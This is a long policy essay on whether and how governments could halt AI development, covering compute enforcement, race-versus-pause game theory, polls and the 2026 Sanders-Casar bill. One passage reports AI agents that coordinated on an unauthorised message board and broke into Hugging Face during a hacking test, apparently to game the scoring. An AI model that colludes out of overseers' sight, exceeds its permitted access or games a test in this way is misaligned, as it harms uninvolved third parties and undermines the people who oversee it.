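A halt becomes harder to enforce as training requires less computing power. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose that a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, and that each training run takes the same time. The table shows how long it would be before a smaller number of chips was enough. The slowest rate is hypothetical and represents a world in which limits on research worked fairly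 well.

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Until 16 chips are enough | Until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 22 years | 28 years |
| 3 times | 8 years | 10 years |
| 60 times | 2 years | 3 years |

If research continued freely, monitoring large sites would stop working within two to eight years. Governments could then lower the limit and monitor chips in offices and, eventually, homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. *The Closing Window* says control would probably be infeasible once a single consumer chip can train a dangerous model.

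So the reply holds for a short halt. A longer one needs limits on research, which would require the state to police individuals after all, though thousands rather than billions. *The Closing Window* suggests that governments would probably need some research limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. A liberal who accepts inspections of data centres but refuses any control over research can therefore consistently support only a brief halt.

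The reply could also fail all at once if somebody trained a dangerous model before the halt began, because a finished model needs only a few chips to run. The largest models that people can download take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. Officials would have to find out who was running the model and what they were using it for.

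The halt drafted by Scher and colleagues let people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, none seemed able to do much to advance AI research. That assumption looks weaker now that Amodei says AI is speeding up the development of its successors. If today's models can already help people find cheaper training methods, a government might have to monitor how people use them, which would mean reading many innocent conversations. This is a reason to halt early, if a government is going to halt at all, and to doubt that a halt starting in 2027 could be as unobtrusive as the one drafted in 2025.

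Preparing for a halt would cost governments much less than enforcing one. *The Closing Window* recommends chips that report their location, mandatory reports on what new models can do, and policies that steer small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning it. These steps would also make it easier to impose an unjustified halt later, which gives liberals a reason to be suspicious of them.

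### How much enforcement a halt can bear

The earlier example of a technology with a 5 percent chance of being dangerous left out enforcement. Going ahead at once was worth 45, on a scale where a safe technology is worth 100. If researchers have a 50 percent chance of discovering the truth during a halt, waiting is worth 60.5, which is 15.5 more. The halt is therefore worth enforcing only if the inspectors' salaries, the lost privacy, the abandoned research and the risk of war together take away no more than 15.5.

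Now suppose the halt has a 20 percent chance of never ending, in which case people lose the whole value of the technology. The value of waiting then falls to 80 percent of 60.5, or 48.4.

| Chance that the halt never ends | Value of waiting | Most that enforcement may cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.5 | 15.5 |
| 10% | 54.5 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 48.4 | 3.4 |
| 30% | 42.4 | The halt is not worthwhile even if enforcement is free |

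The margin disappears when the chance of a permanent halt reaches about 26 percent. Based on Germany's nuclear moratorium and the American rule on supersonic flight, 20 percent seems a reasonable guess for that chance, though an optimistic one if the law has no end date. With these numbers, a legislator could strengthen the case for a halt more by ensuring that it ends than by making it cheaper to enforce.

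If the chance of danger rises to 10 percent, going ahead at once is worth −10, so even a permanent halt, worth 0, would be better. With the same 50 percent chance of learning the truth and a 20 percent chance that the halt never ends, waiting is worth 32.4 if people go ahead only when they know the technology is safe. Enforcement could then cost up to 42.4 before waiting became worse than going ahead at once. The fear of a permanent halt is therefore a strong objection for people who think the danger is small, but it gets much weaker as their estimate of the danger rises.

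The value of a halt also depends on who evades it. If the technology has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous and somebody as careful as the original developers builds it during the halt, the outcome is worth 45, the same as with no halt, and only the spending on enforcement is wasted. But the people who break the law may be less careful, and if their version has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, the outcome is worth −10, which is worse than a permanent halt. A government that stops the most careful developers but misses the reckless ones could leave everyone in more danger than if it had done nothing.

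## Halting while competitors carry on

Developers who want to stop may keep going because they expect someone less careful to take their place. If they are right, a halt that binds only them restricts their liberty and protects nobody. Economists call it "leakage" when a restricted activity moves to people or places that the restriction does not cover.

### Why companies don't stop alone

Suppose two AI companies are deciding whether to halt. Each values a joint halt at 3 and a joint race at 2, because racing is dangerous for both. A company that races alone takes the other's customers and gets 4, leaving its rival with 1. Each company gains a point by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term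 to AI companies and to countries. Anthropic has described its own position similarly. A commentary on Amodei's September essay quotes the company as saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

Liberals have long accepted that the law can help people do something they all want but can't do alone. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill imagined factory workers who would all be better off working nine hours a day instead of ten for nearly the same pay. A worker who went home early by himself would lose his job or a tenth of his wages, and if the others went home early, he could earn extra by staying. Mill thought a law limiting hours might carry out the workers' own wishes. The same argument could justify a halt that AI companies wanted but couldn't arrange themselves. It would not justify imposing one on a start-up that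 thought the danger was imaginary, because the state would still have to show that the start-up was endangering other people.

A liberal would normally prefer the companies to make their own agreement. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes how one might work. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and the other developers are told, so that they can pause related work too. They resume once they meet certain safety thresholds.

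American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a concern for safety may not excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected this defence. Judges might be more lenient towards a brief pause for testing, but a company that wrongly counted on this could owe its customers triple damages.

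Congress could exempt such a pause from antitrust law, and doing so would coerce nobody. POP RDI; RET;'s *dario, please!* (2026), a hostile blog post, accuses Amodei of wanting an antitrust waiver for the leading laboratories, and Yandle's bootleggers would want one. An exemption that covered only safety pauses, not price agreements, would be less suspicious. However, it would not bind companies that refused to join, and would do little to stop members from cheating. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar point about Amodei's proposal for independent monitors, arguing that bank regulators are effective because the government can punish the banks.

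### The workers' petition and a six-week delay

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 had signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control.

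The petition did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later. Some went further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive.

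The petition is evidence that many people inside the industry want a restraint they don't think their employers can exercise alone, which is the condition in Mill's example. It can't show that the whole industry wants one, because employees who disagreed didn't sign. It was also partly the companies' own project, since Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, reports that outside analysts who checked the petition's claims found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thought other parts of the case less clear.

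Companies can stop alone for a short time. Altman said that the break-in at Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause training, and in November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

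Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, which helps explain why the effect is so small. The company also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new model for research on AI capabilities. If it kept doing this as progress accelerated, the forecasters expect that full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. These estimates are uncertain and come from one model, but they suggest that a halt on training alone might delay progress by much less than the length of the halt.

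### When stopping serves a state's own interest

A government can make all the companies in its territory stop together, but not those abroad, so states may face the same dilemma as companies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could nevertheless be in each state's own interest.

In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. Both lose *C* if the winner loses control of its system. The chance of that is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A state's expected payoff is:

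P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

Here *s* is the state's own level of safety and *r* is its rival's. Each equals 1 if that state pauses and 0.85 if it races. Racing also makes a state more likely to win. If the two are evenly matched and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, a state that races while its rival pauses wins about 82 percent of the time. The table gives the payoffs for such a state when the winner takes everything (*W* = 1).

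| What the two states do | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 5, a state should pause if it expects its rival to pause and race if it expects its rival to race, so the outcome depends on trust. When *C* is 10, the state should pause in either case.

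Pausing alongside a rival that also pauses is in a state's interest if:

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*q* / (1 − *s*) − 1

In this formula, *s* is 0.85, *q* is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and *B* measures how much racing improves its chances. For evenly matched states, the threshold is about 1.6, rising to about 8.9 if the rival races. A government with a *C* of 1.6 would accept up to a 39 percent risk of catastrophe to turn certain defeat into victory, and one with a *C* of 8.9 would accept up to 10 percent. Many people would refuse even a 10 percent risk of extinction, so neither threshold looks hard to reach.

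The thresholds differ when one state is ahead. If the leader would win 90 percent of the time, it should pause once *C* reaches about 1, even if its rival races. The rival should join only once *C* reaches about 3.7, because it has less to lose by gambling. Between those values, the leader pauses and the rival tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

However, their "pause" is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt, because a state that pauses can still win the race, and if both pause, one of them still gets a perfectly safe superintelligence. Suppose instead that a state that halts has no chance of winning, and that each state values a joint halt at 0.5. The joint halt is then stable if *C* is above about 2.3. But if the rival races, halting is worse than racing by 0.425 however large *C* is, because the world faces the same 15 percent risk whoever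 wins. Halting alone could still make sense if it led the rival to take more care, or if the rival was much further from success. Otherwise the model supports a joint halt but counts against a halt by one country.

There is little evidence that governments' *C* is high enough. Roussel and colleagues point to the open letters of 2023, Western opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit, and the safety institutes that followed. These show growing concern, but not how governments would weigh a catastrophe against victory. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition, but the group claims only that the conditions for a moratorium "may be closer than commonly assumed".

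In the model, progress in AI may raise *C* by making the danger more vivid, but it also raises the thresholds by making states surer that superintelligence is possible. If they were moderately uncertain about this, the thresholds for evenly matched states would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

### Belrose on why a pause would backfire

AI researcher Nora Belrose made the best-known case against a one-sided pause in a 2023 essay that placed the burden of proof on the pause's supporters. She expected that only some countries would join, and that the researchers who cared least about safety would move to the remaining countries or work for them remotely. She also argued that illegal laboratories could rent computers abroad, and that governments outside the pause would try to attract investment while it lasted. She concluded that AI would continue to advance, but with less careful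 people developing it.

Belrose also feared what would happen when the pause ended. Most proposals did not cover research on chips, whose performance for a given price had been doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, developers could suddenly buy 16 times as much computing power for the same money after a ten-year pause. She thought most of the danger came from sudden jumps, because people learn to control each system by studying a slightly weaker one. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but a government that saw foreign rivals catching up might be too impatient to do so, which could make the jump worse.

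The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts and what it covers. At the rate Belrose gives, two years of better chips would increase computing power per dollar by only about 1.7 times. If research on training methods also continued and cut the computing power needed to a third each year, the combined gain over those two years would be nearly 16 times. This is one reason the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues restricts research on both chips and training methods.

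Belrose's comparison also assumed that AI would advance gradually if nobody interfered. That was reasonable in 2023, but Amodei now describes drastic acceleration even though there has been no pause. If AI is already speeding up its own development, a government can't avoid sudden jumps by leaving it alone. Supporters of a halt would still have to show that it would make the jumps smaller.

Leakage is harder to answer, because the treaty relies on the United States and China halting together. Carlsmith thinks this would be difficult, but warns against assuming it can't happen, because political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world. Belrose would object even to a successful global pause, since she fears the institutions needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

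Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were still determined to race, American companies would resume their research as slowly as they could without losing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests that it may be good to start with domestic rules, although the group's earlier plan put an international agreement first.

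The best case for a halt by one country is for a short pause as an opening offer, because it limits the loss if the rival doesn't respond. But a country can wait only about as long as its lead lasts, and Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. A liberal could support a short pause if the law ended it automatically when negotiations failed. Without such a limit, American developers would give up their freedom for an agreement that might never come.

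### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

President Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for one. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland, and he said critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). On 26 September, just after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping, he said that the United States would not slow down and compared the warnings to hoaxes. He also ruled out working with China, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

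In the game's terms, Trump puts *W* at 1 and the risk of catastrophe near zero, and on those assumptions racing is the right choice. But if the risk is real, his claim that America leads "by a lot" weakens his case, because a larger lead gives a country more room to be careful. America also has domestic reasons to keep going. Axios reports that about 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

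Trump's tone had changed by 20 November, the day after he met Xi again, in Shenzhen. He said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's published account of the meeting was short and added little, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

Four days before Trump's remarks, Qiushi, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflicted with people's and threatened human survival. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". So official China has acknowledged the danger more openly than Trump has, but there is little sign it would accept a halt. Garekar (2026),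 in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged in September that global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident.

### Would voters accept falling behind?

A government could more easily halt first if its voters would tolerate a foreign lead. The polling company Public First asked about this in six Western countries for Politico between 13 and 15 September, with more than 2,000 respondents in each. Ibrahim gives these results:

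| Country | Would pause more advanced AI | Would let their country fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 51% | 53% |
| Canada | 50% | 53% |
| France | 48% | 43% |
| United States | 48% | 43% |
| Spain | 47% | 42% |
| Germany | 45% | 45% |

*Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (Molotov, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the poll, reports that between 31 and 40 percent wanted AI development to continue, depending on the country. Mentioning foreign competition reduced support for restraint less than one might expect. Even in the United States, 43 percent would accept falling behind and 37 percent would refuse to.

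That is a narrow margin for a policy that might have to last for years, and people give up nothing by telling a pollster they would accept falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites Politico's finding that Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead, so Trump has little electoral reason to give it up. Other polls suggest wider support for slowing down when the question leaves out China. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) covers five American surveys from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 percent said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

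British and Canadian respondents may also find it easier to accept falling behind because their countries don't lead in AI now. Public First did not poll anyone in China, so American voters can't learn from its results whether the Chinese public would want to stop too.

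## The American AI proposals of 2026 and the milder alternatives

Members of Congress who wanted to halt AI development at first cited a break-in, and from November also cited an estimate of how fast AI was improving. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating on a message board OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to have joined mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

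*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release of 3 September from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes some of the agents' messages, including "We should obey collective", and reports that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders and Casar treat the episode as AI escaping human control. METR's finding about the motive suggests that the agents were doing something more like cheating in an exam, without regard for whose computers they were using.

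That still endangers other people. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, so even Rothbard could find an overt act here. But the damage was small, and courts can deal with a break-in of this size. California sued OpenAI over it on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Anyone who supports a halt because of the break-in has to believe that more capable agents would behave the same way with much worse results, and that they will arrive before anyone learns to prevent it.

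The November estimate concerns how soon they might arrive. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. This fits a figure from Anthropic, cited in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, that AI systems completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

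Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at research progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the study. A few days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models.

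Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If progress simply stays at double the old speed, each year will bring two years' worth. But if every year's worth of progress doubles the speed again, the next year's worth takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and any amount of progress would fit into a single year. METR's estimate is evidence for the initial doubling but not for this compounding.

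Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, doubts that AI is anywhere near such an explosion. He points out that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but their output has grown only moderately. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they still have to decide which tasks to hand over. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Outsiders have trouble judging between them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

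### What the Sanders-Casar bill covers

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a system counts as superintelligence if it outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

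The sponsors first proposed a lower threshold. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its model Astra the same day. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person. If he was right, the first version of the proposal would have banned Astra.

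The newer wording is safer, but much would depend on whose performance a court used as the standard. A system might beat the average adult at most mental tasks and still lose to a specialist at each of them. The part about destroying humanity is difficult for another reason, which is that nobody can test for that ability directly.

The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is ten times the upper limit in the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would stop companies from training another model with that much computation. AI could still advance beyond its early 2023 level. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a developer who stayed just under the threshold in late 2026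 could build a system that would have needed 27 times as much computing power in late 2023.

The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. This is more definite than waiting for scientists to agree that AI is safe, but it leaves the timing to the government. The officials who paused virus experiments in 2014 finished more than two years late. Congress would have to fund the department, and a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or shorten it by quickly appointing people who would write weak rules.

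The pause would also achieve fairly little. Officials would spend it hiring people and drafting regulations, and the sponsors' summaries include no questions for researchers to answer in the meantime. The country would gain rules more than knowledge, as it did after the recombinant DNA halt. That may be enough for someone who thinks the main danger is that nobody is in charge, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped to learn whether a superintelligence can be controlled.

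After the pause, a licensing rule would replace the moratorium. A company would need a charter from the department before it could build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that the company would also have to submit a plan before development and get approval before public release.

### The forbidden traits

The bill could make a system illegal long before anyone would call it superintelligent. In an article for Reason on 19 November, Del Schlangen quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them, and the ban would also cover use inside a company.

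Schlangen and Roll Call together name five of the traits. These traits fit the harm principle to very different degrees, as this rough assessment shows.

| Forbidden capacity | Danger to other people | Whether today's systems have it |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Very great, though the same biology helps to make vaccines | Probably to some degree |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | Great, though defenders need the same skill | Yes, as the July break-in showed |
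| Deceiving humans | Depends entirely on the use | Yes, since any chatbot can write a convincing lie |
| Modifying its own functions | None until a change makes the system harmful | Probably in limited ways, since agents can edit software |
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Indirect, through the systems it helps to build | Arguable |

None of these capacities is quite like Mill's poison used only for murder, although skill at designing weapons comes closest. The ability to deceive is least like it, because a model needs that ability to write a detective story.

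The sponsors answer that the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company that could remove them might keep its model. Developers may be able to remove knowledge of nerve agents, for example by leaving certain papers out of the training data. Hacking ability is harder to remove, because finding flaws in software is a large part of what programmers want a model to do.

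### Reason's objections

Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do, not for any harm they had done. He is right about what the bill does, but there is an economic case for doing it. The firm in the earlier example would accept a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm for a gain of $50 billion, because it can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth. If the government would dissolve the firm merely for building the system, and had an even chance of finding out, the firm would expect to lose $500 billion and would drop the project. This penalty works better than damages because the government doesn't have to wait for a disaster before imposing it.

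By the same arithmetic, a vague definition could deter the firm from building a harmless system. If it saw even a 10 percent chance that a court would count the system as forbidden, it would expect to lose $100 billion, twice what it hoped to gain. Liberals want criminal laws to be clear partly for this reason, and American courts can strike down a law that gives people no fair notice of what it forbids.

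Schlangen also objects that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. The missing definition matters less than it seems to, because the first forbidden trait, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development, describes much the same thing. But that wording is a problem too. Schlangen accepts that people could argue over whether the doubling METR found was "great", but thinks that "automate" plainly covers the models AI companies have now.

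That reading is open to doubt. Narayanan distinguishes automating tasks from automating a whole process, and the bill uses the word "process". A model that does a quarter of a company's research with little supervision has automated many tasks while people still choose what to investigate. A defence lawyer could reasonably argue that such a model has not automated the process, but an engineer would want to know before any trial whether the bill covers it.

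The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means being aware of a serious and unjustified risk and ignoring it, so an engineer who had no reason to suspect a forbidden trait should not be liable. Liberals already accept some punishment for recklessness that hurts nobody, such as firing a gun in a crowded street. But AI developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they know that frontier models tend to be good at finding flaws in software. Almost anyone who trained one would therefore knowingly risk producing a forbidden trait.

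Sanders and Casar's bill sets a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison, which they compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. One federal law sets the same maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, but only for people who act wilfully or knowingly. Under the bill, a researcher might face that sentence for disregarding signs that a model could hack. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, companies would face forced dissolution and the loss of their charter, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

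The most damaging objection is that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Schlangen's best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said in the press release introducing the bill that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both as forbidden traits. If a court accepted the sponsors' description, the law would amount to a recall of those models, and since it covers possession, people who had downloaded one might be breaking the law too.

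Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs. His statement fairly describes the pause, which has a size limit, but is harder to reconcile with the ban on traits, which Schlangen describes as applying to any system that has one of them. Congress could solve the problem by exempting models released before a certain date, but that would also protect today's leading companies from newcomers with better models.

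### Promises, China and a permanent ban

Sanders and Casar also present the bill as a way to make AI companies keep their promises. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate and lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. The sponsors say none of the three companies has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises.

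The companies' commitments to stop under certain conditions were statements of policy, not contracts with the public, and each company reserved the right to judge when the danger had arrived. This weakens the liberal case for enforcing them in court, which is that liberals care about promises and that enforcing one hardly imposes a new restraint. Still, a company that has made such a commitment can't easily argue that stopping would be wrong in principle.

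Sympathetic critics find the bill's permanent ban the hardest part to accept. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, opposes it in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), although he asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023. He thinks the country may need a pause, perhaps for years, until people understand regulation and alignment much better. He objects to a ban that is permanent and binds only the United States. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously, but wanted "a more measured approach".

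The bill would direct the new department and the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence. American companies would have to pause in the meantime, and the pause would not end automatically if negotiations failed. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill anyway. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course, according to Fortune. The magazine said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

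### Casar's "skinny bill"

Casar has since suggested a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). In early November, the day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI". He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be a priority in the new Congress and might even attract some Republicans. The ban would last until people had better control of the situation, so it would be a moratorium, though with a vague condition for ending it.

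A liberal has reason to prefer this, because it would restrain the few companies that use AI to build its successors and leave their customers alone. It also addresses the development most likely to make the danger grow faster than anyone can respond. Narayanan doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, but he thinks a closed loop in which AI improves itself without people is a better target for regulation than superintelligence, computing power or the amount of harm done.

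When asked how his ban would work, however, Casar pointed to the larger bill, whose wording on this subject is among its weakest parts. Inspectors can count chips from outside a company, but to find a closed loop they would have to know who chose the next experiment and whether anybody understood the reasons. A better rule might start from Narayanan's view that people don't need to take part in every task, only at enough points to oversee the whole process. A law could name those points, for instance by requiring a person to approve each large training run. Companies would then know what to do, although a manager could comply by approving every run without careful review.

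The narrower bill would not address other dangers, such as someone using an existing model to attack a hospital. It also would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents responsible were taking a test rather than designing new models.

### What the milder measures leave exposed

Several proposals would restrain companies less than either bill.

| Measure | Who has to change what they do | What it leaves exposed |
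|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody, since the guidelines are voluntary | Everything that happens before a company deploys an agent |
| White House accord | The companies that agreed to it | Companies outside it, and members that break their word |
| One company's delay | That company | The rest of the industry |
| Evaluators inside companies | Companies that must admit them | Dangers nobody can measure yet |
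| Speed limits | Every frontier developer | Harm from systems that already exist |

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders announced his bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that the act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for organisations that deploy AI agents. Few liberals could object to the guidelines, because they are only advice. But the July break-in happened while a developer was testing its own agents, and the guidelines are meant for deployment.

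The voluntary accord that the White House reached with leading AI companies in September doesn't formally coerce anyone, and Londoño welcomed it largely for that reason. But companies may find it hard to refuse the government, because the Commerce Department showed in June that it could take two of Anthropic's models off the market with an unpublished order. A statute at least defines what officials may demand. The accord is also unlikely to produce a slowdown, because it depends on a president who has repeatedly rejected one.

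Reason would prefer developers to slow down by themselves, and Anthropic has partly done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This is a small moratorium on deployment, which will end when the company itself finds that the filters are good enough.

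This restricts no one else's liberty, and it gives Anthropic's researchers time they say they need. It protects the public very little, because the forecasters who modelled the training delay expect it to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Casar objects that voluntary commitments reflect each company's own tolerance for risk, which he says "is not how this works in any other industry". He exaggerates, since most American products need no federal approval, though aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors do.

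### Amodei's plan for the whole industry

In his September essay, Amodei went beyond self-restraint and asked for independent evaluators inside AI companies, tests of new models, and limits on how fast companies advance, supported by federal regulation and international coordination.

METR's evaluators, working inside Anthropic, saw data that no outsider could have collected and told the public that progress had roughly doubled in speed. They also concluded that Anthropic's own risk report of August had understated the acceleration, which is evidence that a company's account of itself needs checking. But Anthropic chose what to redact, and the evaluators had no power to slow anything down. A law could give evaluators a right to publish their conclusions, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details. This would restrict a company far less than a halt would.

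A discussion draft in the House of Representatives would do part of this. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* describes a bill that would give a statutory basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, and provide for independent verification organisations. Both would be limited by the quality of the available tests, and testing can itself cause accidents, as it did in July.

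Of the milder alternatives, a speed limit comes closest to a moratorium. Suppose the rate of progress has doubled, so that a dangerous system will arrive in one year instead of two. Restoring the old rate would delay it by a year, and so would a one-year halt followed by a return to the doubled rate. But under the speed limit, researchers would have twice as long with each of the last systems before the dangerous one, and those are probably the most useful to study. A halt would be better if today's systems were already too dangerous to build on.

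A moratorium would also be better than a speed limit if nobody could measure speed. METR's estimate covers tasks with a clear definition of success, and a company could stay within a limit on progress at those tasks while its models improved at something else, such as persuading people. An inspector can tell much more easily whether a large training run is happening. So a speed limit might need more judgement from officials than a moratorium, and nearly as much monitoring.

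### Who should set the pace

In his essay on Amodei's plan, Karpf asks who should do the pacing. When Anthropic delays a training run, its managers decide, and people who might die in an accident have no say. Under the White House accord, the president and the companies decide together. The Sanders-Casar bill would give the decision to a cabinet department, which at least answers to elected politicians but knows much less about the systems. Karpf thinks bank supervision works because the government can punish banks, and neither Anthropic's delay nor the accord gives it that power over AI companies.

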